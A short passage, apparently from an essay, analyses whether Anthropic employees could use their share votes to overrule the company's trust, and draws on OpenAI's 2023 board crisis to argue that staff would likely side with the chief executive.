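Even a newcomer majority couldn't use these votes to take over the company. If Mowshowitz is right, employees can overrule the trust only together with the founders, and "limited matters" presumably doesn't include launches. Newcomers could use their votes to support either side in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

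OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that Anthropic's employees would side with Amodei over the trust. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the petition supporting the chief executive against the board. There seems to be no public count of signatures by joining date, but so few people didn't sign that most of the longer-serving staff must have signed. Anthropic's employees hear from Amodei every two weeks, and most have probably never met a trustee. The employees also own a lot of stock, which could lose value if the trust tried to slow the company down. How votes are split between newcomers and veterans might therefore make little difference to the result.
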